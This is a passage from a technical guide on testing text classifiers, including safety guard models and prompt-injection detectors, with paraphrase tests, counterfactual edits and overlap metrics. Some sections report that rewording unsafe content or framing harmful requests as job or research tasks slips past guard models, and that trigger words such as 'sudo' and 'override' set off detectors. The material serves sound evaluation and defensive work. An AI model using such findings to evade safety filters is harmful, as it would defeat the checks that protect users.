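The 64% figure is probably too low for filtering paraphrases, because only about a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent. The judge wrongly accepted 108 of the 1,041 others, or about 10%. If 90% of a paraphraser's attempts are good and the judge's error rates stay the same, about 98% of the paraphrases the judge accepts will be good. However, a paraphraser's failures are usually close in meaning to the original, which makes them harder to spot than loosely related sentences. A model that judges its own paraphrases may also repeat the misreading that caused the error.

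Some of the pairs that Pinneri and Louizos present as paraphrases seem to differ in meaning. One pair is "I cannot assist with that" and "Let's move on to another topic." In another, the original is a statement that mentally disabled people should be kept away from the rest of society, and the paraphrase recommends this "for their own protection". One guard model's safety score rose from 0.26 for the original to 0.87 for the paraphrase. The paraphrase is still objectionable, but it adds a kinder motive, so the change in meaning may explain part of the change in score.

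### Who should write the paraphrases

People tend to reuse the words of the sentence they are paraphrasing. One remedy is to give them a list of *taboo words*, which are words that earlier paraphrases used too often and that they must avoid. *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* (2023) repeated, with ChatGPT, an earlier study that had paid people to reword requests about personal finance. The people wrote freely in the first round, then had to avoid three taboo words in the second and six in the third. Under the same rules, ChatGPT's paraphrases varied more than the people's in vocabulary and sentence structure.

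Texts from one language model can vary and still share stylistic habits. These habits affect a test when the classifier has learned to associate them with a class. Suppose a developer used a language model to generate the fraudulent training messages but took the genuine ones from real correspondence. The classifier may have learned that polished, machine-written text is fraudulent. If the evaluator then has a language model reword only the frauds, the classifier may catch them by their style and appear to have understood their meaning.

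Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, shows how well such traces survive rewording. He trained a simple word-based classifier to tell which of seven language models had written a passage about financial risk. It was right 98.7% of the time on the original passages and 53.1% of the time after a different model had paraphrased them. But distinguishing machine-written passages from human ones remained almost perfectly easy after paraphrasing, with an AUC above 0.9999. (The task was easier than it sounds, because the machine texts were summaries and the human ones were extracts from company filings.)

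Rewriting the genuine messages as well gives both classes the same new style. If the classifier reacts to that style, the evaluator will see false alarms on the genuine messages. Rewriting can shift predictions in this way. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) tested classifiers that guess the traits of a text's author and found that they guessed older age groups more often when a language model had rewritten the same texts.

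However, rewriting both classes can't remove every difference between the originals. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that classifiers could still identify which model wrote a text, with accuracy well above chance, after another model had summarised it. If the original fraudulent messages were machine-written and the genuine ones weren't, the rewrites may still carry traces of that difference. In that case, the evaluator needs originals from the same kind of source for both classes.

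Using several writers makes it less likely that one writer's habits will decide the result. Ertan and colleagues had three language models from different companies paraphrase their texts, and averaged the results. The evaluator should record who wrote each item and report the classifier's score for each writer as well as the average, which would hide a classifier doing well on one model's paraphrases and badly on everyone else's. The model that generated the training data is a poor choice of writer, and including some paraphrases written by people provides a check on all the models.

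#### Testing for giveaways in the format

Rewriting can also leave differences in layout. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten sets of scientific documents used to test detectors of machine-written text. On three sets of paper abstracts, four formatting features (line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes) alone separated human from machine text with an AUC of 0.943 to 0.997. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, while most of the machine-written ones were a single block of text.

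An evaluator can run the same kind of check on a paraphrase test by training a small classifier to tell positive from negative items using only features such as length, punctuation and spacing, then scoring it on items held back from training. A score well above chance means that the two classes can be told apart without using the words.

Replacing line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces, and using one style of quotation mark and dash, removes the simplest differences but not all of them. After Voznyuk and Grabovoy standardised the format of those abstracts, their full set of 27 surface features still gave F1 scores of about 0.73 to 0.75. On two other datasets, the score stayed above 0.93 because the machine-written texts used words of a different average length.

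### Freezing the test set

The evaluator should finish the label checks and save the test set before scoring any classifier. An evaluator who has seen the scores may look for flawed paraphrases only among the items the classifier got wrong. Removing only those raises the score, because flawed items that the classifier got right stay in the test set. Any later correction should apply the same rule to every item.

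The opposite problem occurs when someone selects items because models fail on them. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find conversations in which chatbots misuse stored information about a user, favouring cases where three chosen models failed. They then tested the best candidates on three other models and had people review every item. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but its failure rates can't be taken as the rates in ordinary conversations. A paraphrase test that kept only the rewordings a classifier got wrong would also exaggerate the classifier's weakness.

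The evaluator has to fix the classifier's threshold in advance, like the word matcher's. The malicious-prompt detector in *GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) had an F1 score on a 50-item test of 0.77 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65. A drop of 0.15 between originals and paraphrases would be meaningless if the evaluator had tuned the threshold on the originals alone.

### What new prompts have revealed about safety classifiers

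Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared guard models on about 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that he wrote for the study. All nine models in the comparison did worse on the new prompts. The table shows four of them, with a rule that flags everything added for comparison:

| Classifier | Public prompts | New prompts | Change in points |
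|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | −57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | −45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | −37.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | −6.5 |
| flag every prompt | about 62% | 93.1% | about +32 |

Young concludes that high scores on public prompts may come from overfitting or from training on the test prompts, and that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B generalises best. The last row shows that these accuracies are not directly comparable. Harmful prompts made up 135 of the 145 new prompts, compared with about 800 of the 1,300 public ones. Granite-3.2 was more accurate on harmless prompts than on harmful ones, so the different mix alone would lower its accuracy on the new prompts by about 5 points.

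The published figures allow a rough comparison on the harmful prompts only. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of those in the public collections but at most 49 of the 135 new ones, or 36%, so the mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains little of its drop in accuracy. Granite-3.2 caught about half in both sets, which is consistent but poor. It also classified only 65.7% of all harmless prompts correctly, against 91.2% for Qwen3Guard. A small gap between the two sets does not show that a classifier is good, since one that guesses at random would have no gap.

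The cause of Qwen3Guard's collapse is less clear. The new prompts weren't paraphrases of the public ones. In many public prompts, the writer openly asks for something harmful, while many of the new ones present the request as part of somebody's job or research. To judge these, a classifier has to decide what the writer intends, and it could fail at that without having memorised anything. Young also chose prompt styles that he expected to be difficult, and acknowledges that this could bias the results.

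The two sets may even have been labelled using different definitions of "harmful". One of the new prompts that Young prints is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away access or information. Many reasonable people would call that question harmless. The annotators agreed closely on the labels for the new prompts (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that doesn't mean Qwen3Guard's developers used the same definition.

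#### A detector that fell from 1.000 to 0.000

Neves and colleagues report an even more extreme result for another company's detector, protectai-v2. It had an F1 score of 1.000 on their 50-item test, which a language model wrote and which they acknowledge may repeat publicly known attacks. On 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests, it scored 0.000. They interpret this as evidence of memorisation and a complete failure to generalise.

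An F1 score of zero means only that the detector caught none of the harmful requests at the threshold used. It also flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. This can't be the best score over all thresholds, as the paper presents it, because flagging all 200 requests, half of them harmful, would give an F1 of about 0.67. The detector's AUC was 0.600, which is weak but better than an F1 of zero suggests.

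Purpose matters here as well. protectai-v2 looks for prompt injection. The positive examples in JBB-Behaviors are requests for harmful content, and a plain request for something harmful needn't contain any injected instructions. A detector that ignores it may be doing its job. The result is good evidence that the detector shouldn't serve as a general filter for harmful requests, but it says little about whether the detector memorised the wording of injection attacks. (The GuardNet detector itself fell from 0.92 to 0.71 on the same prompts, only just above the score for flagging everything.)

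#### What a matched design adds

In a matched design, each new item is a paraphrase of an old one, so both sets contain the same requests in the same proportions, and the definition of the class stays the same. Pinneri and Louizos used this design to test six guard models from three families, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. They paraphrased chatbot responses and counted how often at least one paraphrase of a response changed a model's verdict.

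Paraphrasing changed the classification of fewer than 1% of the responses that a model had confidently classified as safe. For responses confidently classified as unsafe, the figure was between 36% and 75%, depending on the model. Differences in topic or class proportions can't explain this, because each response was compared with its own paraphrase.

These rates still need careful interpretation. Several are round numbers such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that few responses were in the confidently unsafe group. The rates also depend on how many paraphrases each response has, because a response counts if any of its paraphrases changes the verdict. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, a response with ten paraphrases would have about a 40% chance of being counted. Some of the paraphrases also weren't quite equivalent to the original responses, as the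 examples above show.

For Qwen3Guard, a matched test would reword the public prompts without changing the requests or how explicit they are. If accuracy stayed close to 91%, unfamiliar wording would not explain the fall to 33.8%, and the more likely cause would be how requests are presented in the new prompts. If accuracy fell most of the way to 33.8%, the model probably depended heavily on the public wording. For protectai-v2, the equivalent test would reword the 50 items it got right, keeping the attacks and threshold the same.

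Adding a set of light revisions would separate the effect of new words from the effect of a new writer. The person who paraphrases the originals would also revise each one lightly, keeping most of its words. Voznyuk and Grabovoy used a similar control when they compared each formatting change with a *placebo*, an edit of the same kind that shouldn't make the text look any more human. If a classifier loses 20 points on the full paraphrases and 2 on the light revisions, the change of vocabulary is the likely cause. If it loses 20 on both, it is probably reacting to the writer's style.

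## Building counterfactual tests

A *counterfactual test* uses messages that keep most of a fraud's words but should be labelled genuine. It shows how a classifier treats a genuine message that resembles a fraud in its training data. A paraphrase test can't show this. If it contains only reworded frauds, a filter that flags every message gets a perfect score. Adding reworded genuine messages reveals that flaw, but those messages share few words with any training example.

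### Four kinds of edit

Each of these edits turns a fraudulent payment request into a genuine message:

| Edit | Before (fraud) | After (genuine) | Shared tokens / tokens in either | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| negation | Pay the customs fee with gift cards | Never pay the customs fee with gift cards | 7 / 8 | 0.88 |
| role reversal | Transfer your deposit to us and we will send the keys | Send the keys to us and we will transfer your deposit | 11 / 11 | 1.00 |
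| quotation | Move the payroll money to this account before noon | A scammer wrote "move the payroll money to this account before noon" | 9 / 12 | 0.75 |
| harmless use of an alarming word | Please wire the money to the new account tonight | Please wire the lamp to the new switch tonight | 6 / 10 | 0.60 |

An overlap matcher that stored the four frauds and uses a threshold of 0.5 flags all four genuine messages. (The "do not transfer" warning from the section on marker deletion, with an overlap of 0.73, is another negation.) Raising the threshold to 0.9 would fix three of the errors but not the role reversal. That message uses exactly the same words as the rental scam, but in it a landlord offers to return a deposit. Comparing two-word runs helps only a little, because the two rental messages still share 8 of their 12 distinct runs.

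The evaluator can build a counterfactual test by editing frauds from the training data, whereas the originals for a paraphrase test must come from outside it. Each edit reverses the correct label, so remembering the original can't raise the classifier's score. The evaluator should still compare each edited message with the whole training set. If the set already contains the same warning about gift cards, a matcher that copies the label of its nearest example will get the item right. The most useful items are closer to a training fraud than to any genuine training message.

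A classifier could also pass all the negation items by letting through any message that contains "not" or "never", so the test needs some frauds that contain those words, such as "Do not delay, pay the customs fee with gift cards". It also needs frauds that contain quotations, such as 'The director wrote "move the payroll money to this account before noon"'. This message differs from the genuine version only in who supposedly wrote the request.

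### Confirming that the label changed

Small edits don't always reverse a label. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) used a program to swap words within sentences from Wikipedia and questions from Quora, then asked people whether each new sentence meant the same as the original. The meaning had changed for 88% of the Wikipedia sentences but only 67% of the Quora questions. The raters sometimes disagreed, as when the program swapped the centuries in a question about why 20th-century music differs so much from 21st-century music, and three of five raters thought the meaning had changed.

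A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Somebody reads each edited text without seeing the original, corrects small errors and discards nonsense.
2. Five people label the text using the definition of the class, again without seeing the original.
3. The evaluator keeps the text only if at least four of them choose the new label.
4. If a text fails and it came from a template, the evaluator checks or drops everything else from that template.

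Zhang and colleagues used the first and third steps. Their raters had to see both sentences because the label described the pair. For *HateCheck*, a test for hate speech detectors, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) had five annotators label each of 3,901 short texts. Agreement was below four out of five for only 22 texts, but they also discarded every other text made from the same templates, 173 texts in total.

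The role reversal above might well fail at step three, because some readers will recognise a landlord returning a deposit while others will suspect a new kind of scam. Adding context, such as a first line about the end of the tenancy, could settle the label but would lower the similarity.

Human checking can also miss obvious errors. Four native speakers verified the labels in *MahaParaphrase*, the collection of Marathi sentence pairs from the previous section, yet one of its printed examples of a non-paraphrase is the same sentence twice. A program can catch mistakes like this by looking for identical texts with opposite labels.

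### HANS and PAWS

The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2019 and tested older models, including BERT. Their designs are still useful, although their scores are out of date.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied natural language inference (deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise). They suspected that models predicted "follows" whenever all the hypothesis's words occurred in the premise. On MNLI, the usual training set, that rule would have been right in 2,158 of the cases where it applied and wrong in 261.

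The HANS test set contains 30,000 pairs of sentences, each a premise and a hypothesis, generated from 30 templates. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of the pairs. In the other half it doesn't, even though the premise contains all its words. For example, "The actor paid the judge" doesn't follow from "The actor was paid by the judge".

Four models that did well on ordinary MNLI pairs were almost always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise. When it didn't, most of their scores were below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT got 39% on pairs whose premise mentions two people doing something together, but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object (for example, "The judge called the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer called the judge").

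The sentences were somewhat hard for people too. Paid online workers averaged 76% accuracy and three linguists 97%. But the workers did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so difficulty can't explain why the models failed on only one half.

PAWS, a test by Zhang and colleagues, checks whether models that detect paraphrases take word order into account. In the standard collection of Quora question pairs, only about 1,000 pairs use exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so a model trained on it sees few examples from which to learn that word order matters. PAWS adds pairs that share the same words but differ in meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". To make them, a program shuffled words of the same grammatical type within a sentence, and a language model filtered out unnatural results. For the Wikipedia part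 of PAWS, translating sentences into German and back produced some high-overlap paraphrases.

BERT scored 90.5% on ordinary question pairs and 33.5% on the PAWS question pairs. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2021) reports similar scores of about 91% and 32%. About 31% of the PAWS question pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "paraphrase" would have scored about the same as BERT.

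HANS and PAWS both measure word overlap between the two sentences of a single input, so neither shows that BERT matches stored training texts. Someone evaluating a fraud filter can't use either dataset's scores or test items as evidence about overlap with the training set.

Both tests keep overlap high while varying the correct label, so overlap no longer predicts the answer. The same design works for a fraud filter if the test set contains frauds and genuine messages that are equally similar to stored frauds. McCoy and colleagues also chose vocabulary that made every sentence plausible. If they had reversed "The student read the book", a model could have rejected the result because books don't read.

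*MahaParaphrase*, which also measures overlap within a pair, extends the idea to the whole range of overlap. It contains 4,000 paraphrases and 4,000 non-paraphrases, with both labels in each of its five similarity bands, so a researcher can compare the two labels at 0–20% overlap as well as at 80–100%. However, the paper doesn't report scores by band, and its best model's overall F1 score of 88.7 could hide a large gap between high-overlap and low-overlap pairs.

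### Contrast sets and HateCheck

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) turned such edits into a general method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They recommend that a dataset's creators, who know best what it should measure, edit some of its test items by hand, usually in ways that change the correct label. The close variants of one original form a *contrast set*.

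Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets, including film reviews and questions about images. For many of these, about a person-week produced roughly 1,000 edited items. Models did worse on the edited items than on the original tests, by up to 25%, although the editors hadn't chosen items to make any model fail. They avoided using a model to select edits because the test would then reflect that model's weaknesses.

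They also define a stricter measure, *contrast consistency*, which counts a set as correct only if the model classifies every text in it correctly. Suppose each set contains one fraudulent text and an edited version that is not fraudulent. A filter that flags everything gets half the texts right but has a consistency of zero.

Before using a contrast set to test for an overlap matcher, the evaluator should compute each edited text's similarity to the training set. The editors judged closeness by eye, and some of their edits are extensive. In one film review, a passage about how the jokes and the story fail becomes a passage about how well they work, with several phrases replaced. An overlap matcher might not flag such an edit simply because too many words have changed.

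HateCheck applies the same principle to single texts. Röttger and colleagues wrote 18 groups of hateful texts and 11 groups of harmless ones, making each harmless text a minimal edit of a hateful one. For example, "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants". (In a three-word sentence, changing one word already lowers the Jaccard similarity to 0.5, so short texts need a lower cut-off for "high overlap".) They tested two BERT models and two commercial products, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. This table gives the percentage of texts each classified correctly:

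| Type of text | Correct label | First BERT model | Second BERT model | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open hatred of a group | hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| negated positive statement ("… lives do not matter") | hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| negated hateful statement ("No … deserves to die") | harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| hateful remark quoted to condemn it | harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
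| neutral mention of a group ("I live with two …") | harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| harmless swearing | harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |

Perspective caught nearly all the open hatred but also flagged 96% of the negated statements. SiftNinja scored very well on the harmless texts only because it flagged almost nothing, and it would have ranked first on a test made only of label-reversing edits.

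The neutral mentions help explain the other failures. The first BERT model flagged about four in five of them, so it may have been reacting to group names rather than to negation. Perspective usually didn't flag neutral mentions, so group names alone can't explain its score of 3.8% on negated statements. It was probably reacting to hostile words, either alone or near a group's name. Harmless swearing didn't mislead any of the four models, so strong language alone wasn't enough to trigger a flag.

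These results don't show whether the models relied on certain words or on overlap with training texts, because Röttger and colleagues didn't measure how similar their items were to each model's training data. Outsiders know little about the training data for the commercial products. An evaluator with access to the training set can distinguish the two by comparing edited items that contain the same alarming words but differ in how similar they are to training examples.

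Some edit types also don't work in every language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

### Inserting trigger words into harmless prompts

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested whether alarming words alone can make prompt-injection defences refuse harmless prompts. They report that inserting a single *trigger token*, a word such as "sudo" or "override" that is common in attacks, raised false refusals by up to 50%.

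The figures behind this come from a less direct comparison. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that five detectors wrongly flagged:

| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LakeraGuard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| protectai-v2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
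| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

The largest rise, 49.4 points for LakeraGuard, is between the first two columns. But the ordinary prompts in the first column are nearly 4,000 texts from other collections, while the second column uses a separate set of 113 prompts with three trigger words each. The prompts in the two columns therefore differ in more than one word.

Comparing the last two columns is fairer, because their prompts differ only in the trigger words. Removing those words lowered false alarms by 0.9 to 30.1 points. The drop for protectai-v2, the detector from the previous section, is strong evidence that it relies on them. LakeraGuard still flagged almost half of the prompts without the trigger words, so most of its 49-point rise must have another cause, perhaps the prompts' subject matter.

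Li and colleagues also describe a better design, with three versions of each prompt: the original, one with an added trigger word, and one with an added random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech. They report that the random terms didn't raise refusals, but give no separate figures for them. For a fraud filter, the three versions might be "The signed invoice is attached", "The urgent signed invoice is attached" and "The recent signed invoice is attached". Both additions change the overlap with a stored example by the same amount, unless that example contains one of the two words. With that exception, if only "urgent" causes a false alarm, the word itself is responsible.

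### Limits of hand-made edits

People who write edits by hand can only test for the shortcuts they think of. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can reveal a model's failure but can't confirm that it has learned the task, because nobody can write every possible variant. A fraud filter that passes tests of negation and quotation may still flag a genuine message as fraud because it uses a fraudster's usual layout.

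One way to decide what to test is to ask people who deal with the real messages. To build HateCheck, a set of tests for hate speech detectors, Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, and combined their answers with earlier research into a list of 59 possible tests. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse to condemn it, and the tests for this became one of the hardest parts of HateCheck. The final version left out topics where people disagree about the correct label, such as humour. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but detectors still have to handle jokes in real use.

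Another remedy is to search the training data for patterns automatically. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, used a program to infer a simple grammar from each dataset and look for phrases that predicted the label. In a collection of film reviews, the program found that phrases like "30 minutes" and "2 hours" came from negative reviews 77% of the time, a pattern few people would have thought to write an edit to test.

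They then used such patterns to edit sentence pairs for natural language inference, and counted how often BERT switched to the answer that the shortcut predicted. It did so for 22% of the sets where the edit replaced a word like "man" with a more general one like "person", 46% where it added an adjective, and 71% where it gave the two sentences opposite adjectives. In that last type, the first sentence might mention black dogs and the second a white ball, which don't contradict each other. A set counted as a failure if any edit in it misled BERT, so the rate for a single edit could be lower.

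Automatic edits can produce odd sentences. A classifier may get the HANS sentence "The lawyer by the actor ran" wrong simply because the phrasing is unusual. Online workers scored 76% on HANS, while an earlier study found that the same population scored 92% on MNLI, which suggests that people had some trouble with such sentences too.

An edit can also change something the evaluator didn't intend to change. When Li and colleagues placed two harmless exam questions in one prompt, a Mistral language model with a defence called SecAlign failed to answer 1% of the questions in first position and 90% of those in second. Putting a fraudulent message inside a quotation also moves its words later in the input, so a filter that is sensitive to position might react to the move rather than the quotation marks.

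A matched edit that keeps the original label helps with both problems. "Always pay the customs fee with gift cards" and "Never pay the customs fee with gift cards" each add one word to the start of the stored fraud message, and both have a similarity of 0.88 to it. Only the second is genuine. If a filter lets both through, it is probably reacting to the edit itself, so its correct answer on the second message should be given little weight.

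### When low overlap counts against the class

A classifier can also treat unfamiliar wording as a sign that an input does *not* belong to the class. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, call this *reverse word-overlap bias*. They trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on another collection of premise-and-hypothesis pairs, grouped by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occurred in the premise (not by Jaccard similarity):

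| Share of hypothesis words in the premise | Correct when the hypothesis follows | Correct when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| all | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 40% to 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| above 0 but below 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| none | 61.6% | 95.2% |

The bias that HANS measures appears almost only in the first row. When a hypothesis that didn't follow from the premise contained even one or two new words, BERT usually classified it correctly. The reverse bias covers a wider range of overlap. With less than 20% overlap, BERT wrongly rejected 44.5% of the hypotheses that did follow.

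Some of that may be real difficulty. Inferring that people are outside because a couple is sitting in the grass takes some knowledge of the world, whereas a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words often needs none. Rajaee and colleagues also warn that the collection contains labelling errors, especially among its less typical pairs.

These figures again concern overlap within an input, but an overlap matcher has the equivalent bias by design, since it lets through anything that doesn't resemble a stored fraud. Label-reversing edits can't reveal this bias because they all have high overlap. The evaluator needs low-overlap frauds, which a paraphrase test supplies, and genuine messages with equally low overlap for comparison. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) describes a way to collect low-overlap sentence pairs by seeking paraphrases that share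 as few words as possible.

Developers who test only high-overlap pairs can overestimate their progress. Rajaee and colleagues tried three methods for reducing overlap bias, and all of them helped on hypotheses that use only words from the premise but don't follow from it. On low-overlap pairs, the corrected models did about as badly as before.

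## Scoring the tests and reading them together

A full test of a fraud filter includes frauds and genuine messages, and each class needs some messages that share many words with a stored fraud and some that share few. Marker deletion produces high-overlap frauds and paraphrasing produces low-overlap ones. Counterfactual edits produce high-overlap genuine messages, and ordinary correspondence on other subjects supplies low-overlap ones. An overlap matcher handles only half of these combinations:

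| | High overlap with a stored fraud | Low overlap with every stored fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | marker-deleted frauds (matcher right) | paraphrased frauds (matcher wrong) |
| Genuine | counterfactual edits (matcher wrong) | unrelated messages (matcher right) |

### An invented example

Here are invented results for three filters, each tested on 100 messages per cell. The numbers are correct answers.

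| Filter | Marker-deleted frauds | Paraphrased frauds | High-overlap genuine | Unrelated genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overlap matcher | 97 | 12 | 8 | 99 |
| linear word model | 92 | 55 | 41 | 97 |
| neural model | 94 | 88 | 85 | 96 |

An evaluator who tested only frauds with the markers deleted and unrelated genuine messages would get 98% for the matcher, 94.5% for the linear model and 95% for the neural model, and would choose the matcher. On the other two cells, the matcher scores 10%, the linear model 48% and the neural model 86.5%.

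A single accuracy figure for all four cells depends on how many messages of each kind the test contains. With equal numbers of each, the matcher gets 54% and the neural model about 91%. But if paraphrased frauds and high-overlap genuine messages together make up less than about 4% of the test, the matcher scores higher. The evaluator should therefore report accuracy for each cell separately.

### The agreement gap

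The *agreement gap* is a classifier's accuracy on the cells where the overlap rule gives the right answer, minus its accuracy on the cells where the rule gives the wrong one. In the example, the gap is 88 points for the matcher, 46.5 for the linear model and 8.5 for the neural model.

Bandel and colleagues used a gap of this kind to measure how much models rely on overlap between the two sentences of a pair. They trained one BERT model for two different lengths of time. The two versions scored 83.8% and 84.5% on ordinary MNLI pairs, which gives no hint of how differently they behaved on high-overlap pairs from HANS:

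| Version | Rule gives the right answer | Rule gives the wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| shorter training | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 |
| longer training | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 |

The longer-trained version had a smaller gap, but it averaged about 53% on these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A smaller gap doesn't show that a model can do the task, so the gap needs to appear next to the accuracy on the cells that contradict the rule.

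Using all four cells also helps to distinguish a matcher from a filter that flags everything. Such a filter gets every high-overlap fraudulent message right and every high-overlap genuine message wrong, so its gap is 100 on those two cells, which makes it look like a matcher, but zero when the low-overlap cells are included.

An evaluator can roughly estimate the gap from an existing test set. For each shortcut their program had found, Friedman and colleagues split the test items containing it by whether it predicted the correct label. When the two sentences contained opposed verbs such as "standing" and "sitting", BERT was right on 99.4% of the items that fitted the shortcut and 55.6% of those that didn't. The frequencies in the training data suggest that the second figure is based on only about a dozen items.

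### Pair consistency

*Pair consistency* is the share of source-and-edit pairs for which the classifier labels both texts correctly. It is contrast consistency for sets of two, and it is most useful for edits that reverse the label.

Suppose that in the invented example, each marker-deleted fraud and each high-overlap genuine message came from the same 100 stored frauds. The matcher got only 8 of the genuine messages right, so it got at most 8 pairs right. It missed only 3 of the frauds, so it got at least 5 pairs right. The table compares these limits with the number of pairs each filter would get right, on average, if its correct answers were scattered at random over the 200 texts:

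| Filter | Correct answers out of 200 | Pairs right if scattered at random | Possible number of pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| overlap matcher | 105 | 27 | 5 to 8 |
| linear word model | 133 | 44 | 33 to 41 |
| neural model | 179 | 80 | 79 to 85 |

The matcher does far worse than it would if its errors were scattered at random, because when it classifies a fraud correctly, it nearly always misclassifies the edited version.

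Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, turned this comparison into a measure called *relative consistency*. It is the probability that an equally accurate model whose correct answers were scattered at random would get no more pairs right than the real one. They applied it to two models from the contrast-set experiments of Gardner and colleagues. A reading-comprehension model got 17.6% of its pairs right and a grammar parser got 17.3%, but the first had a relative consistency of 97.8% and the second roughly zero.

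The parser had to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" belongs to "ate", while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" belongs to "spaghetti". The parser's average accuracy was 55.3%, so if its errors had been scattered at random, it would have got both sentences right in about 31% of pairs. Gardner and colleagues concluded that it almost never changed its answer when the phrase changed. An overlap matcher fails on counterfactual edits in the same way, by keeping its answer when the correct one has changed.

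A high relative consistency is weaker evidence than a low one. Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that the calculation assumes all items are equally hard. If some sources are easier than others, any model will tend to get both texts right or both wrong, which raises its consistency.

### Regression on similarity

The four cells reduce overlap to "high" or "low". To use the actual similarities, the evaluator can fit a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a correct answer change with the similarity $s$:

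$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

A test for an overlap matcher should set $s$ to the nearest-training similarity computed over just the stored frauds, because the matcher compares messages only with those.

Frauds and genuine messages need separate regressions, because high overlap makes a matcher more accurate on frauds but less accurate on genuine messages. In the invented example, the matcher is right on 52.5% of high-overlap messages and 55.5% of low-overlap ones, so a regression on both classes together would show almost no effect. With the classes separated, high overlap multiplies the odds of a correct answer on a fraud by 237 for the matcher, 9.4 for the linear model and 2.1 for the neural model. On genuine messages, it divides the odds by about 1,100, 47 and 4 respectively.

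The regression can also include the length of each message, its writer and the type of fraud, which may differ between high-overlap and low-overlap messages. Even so, a slope doesn't prove that the stored examples cause the correct answers, because messages unlike anything in the training set may simply be harder to classify.

Retraining can test this directly. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) studies CLIP, a model that learned to recognise images from captioned pictures. Its accuracy on test images was strongly correlated with their similarity to the nearest training image. A new model trained without the images closest to the test set was much less accurate than one trained after random removal. For a fraud filter, the equivalent is to remove the stored frauds most similar to the test frauds, retrain, and compare the result with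 that of retraining after removing the same number of other frauds.

### One threshold for every cell

The gap, pair consistency and the regression all depend on which messages the filter flags, and therefore on its threshold. Lowering the threshold improves the results on both kinds of fraud and worsens them on both kinds of genuine message. An evaluator who chose a low threshold for the paraphrase test and a high one for the counterfactual test could make a poor filter look good on both.

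The evaluator should therefore choose one threshold on validation data before the test and use it for all four cells. It should be the threshold the finished product will use. Bayizere warns that the thresholds a developer tunes, tests and deploys can come to differ without anyone noticing, and found two such mismatches in his own medical system. The system now will not start if its settings differ from those saved with the model.

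Another weakness of his acceptance test was that it measured only the share of critical cases the model caught. A model passed with 97.5% because it labelled almost every urgent case as critical too, and it got only 0.8% of the urgent cases right. A pass mark based only on marker-deleted frauds would have the same weakness.

The evaluator can compute the AUC, the ranking measure that Fomin used, for paraphrased frauds against high-overlap genuine messages. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a filter that ranks messages well but has a badly placed threshold would still get a high AUC. In the invented example, the matcher's AUC can't be above 0.19, because 88% of the paraphrased frauds fall below its threshold and 92% of the high-overlap genuine messages reach it.

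### Comparing two classifiers on the same items

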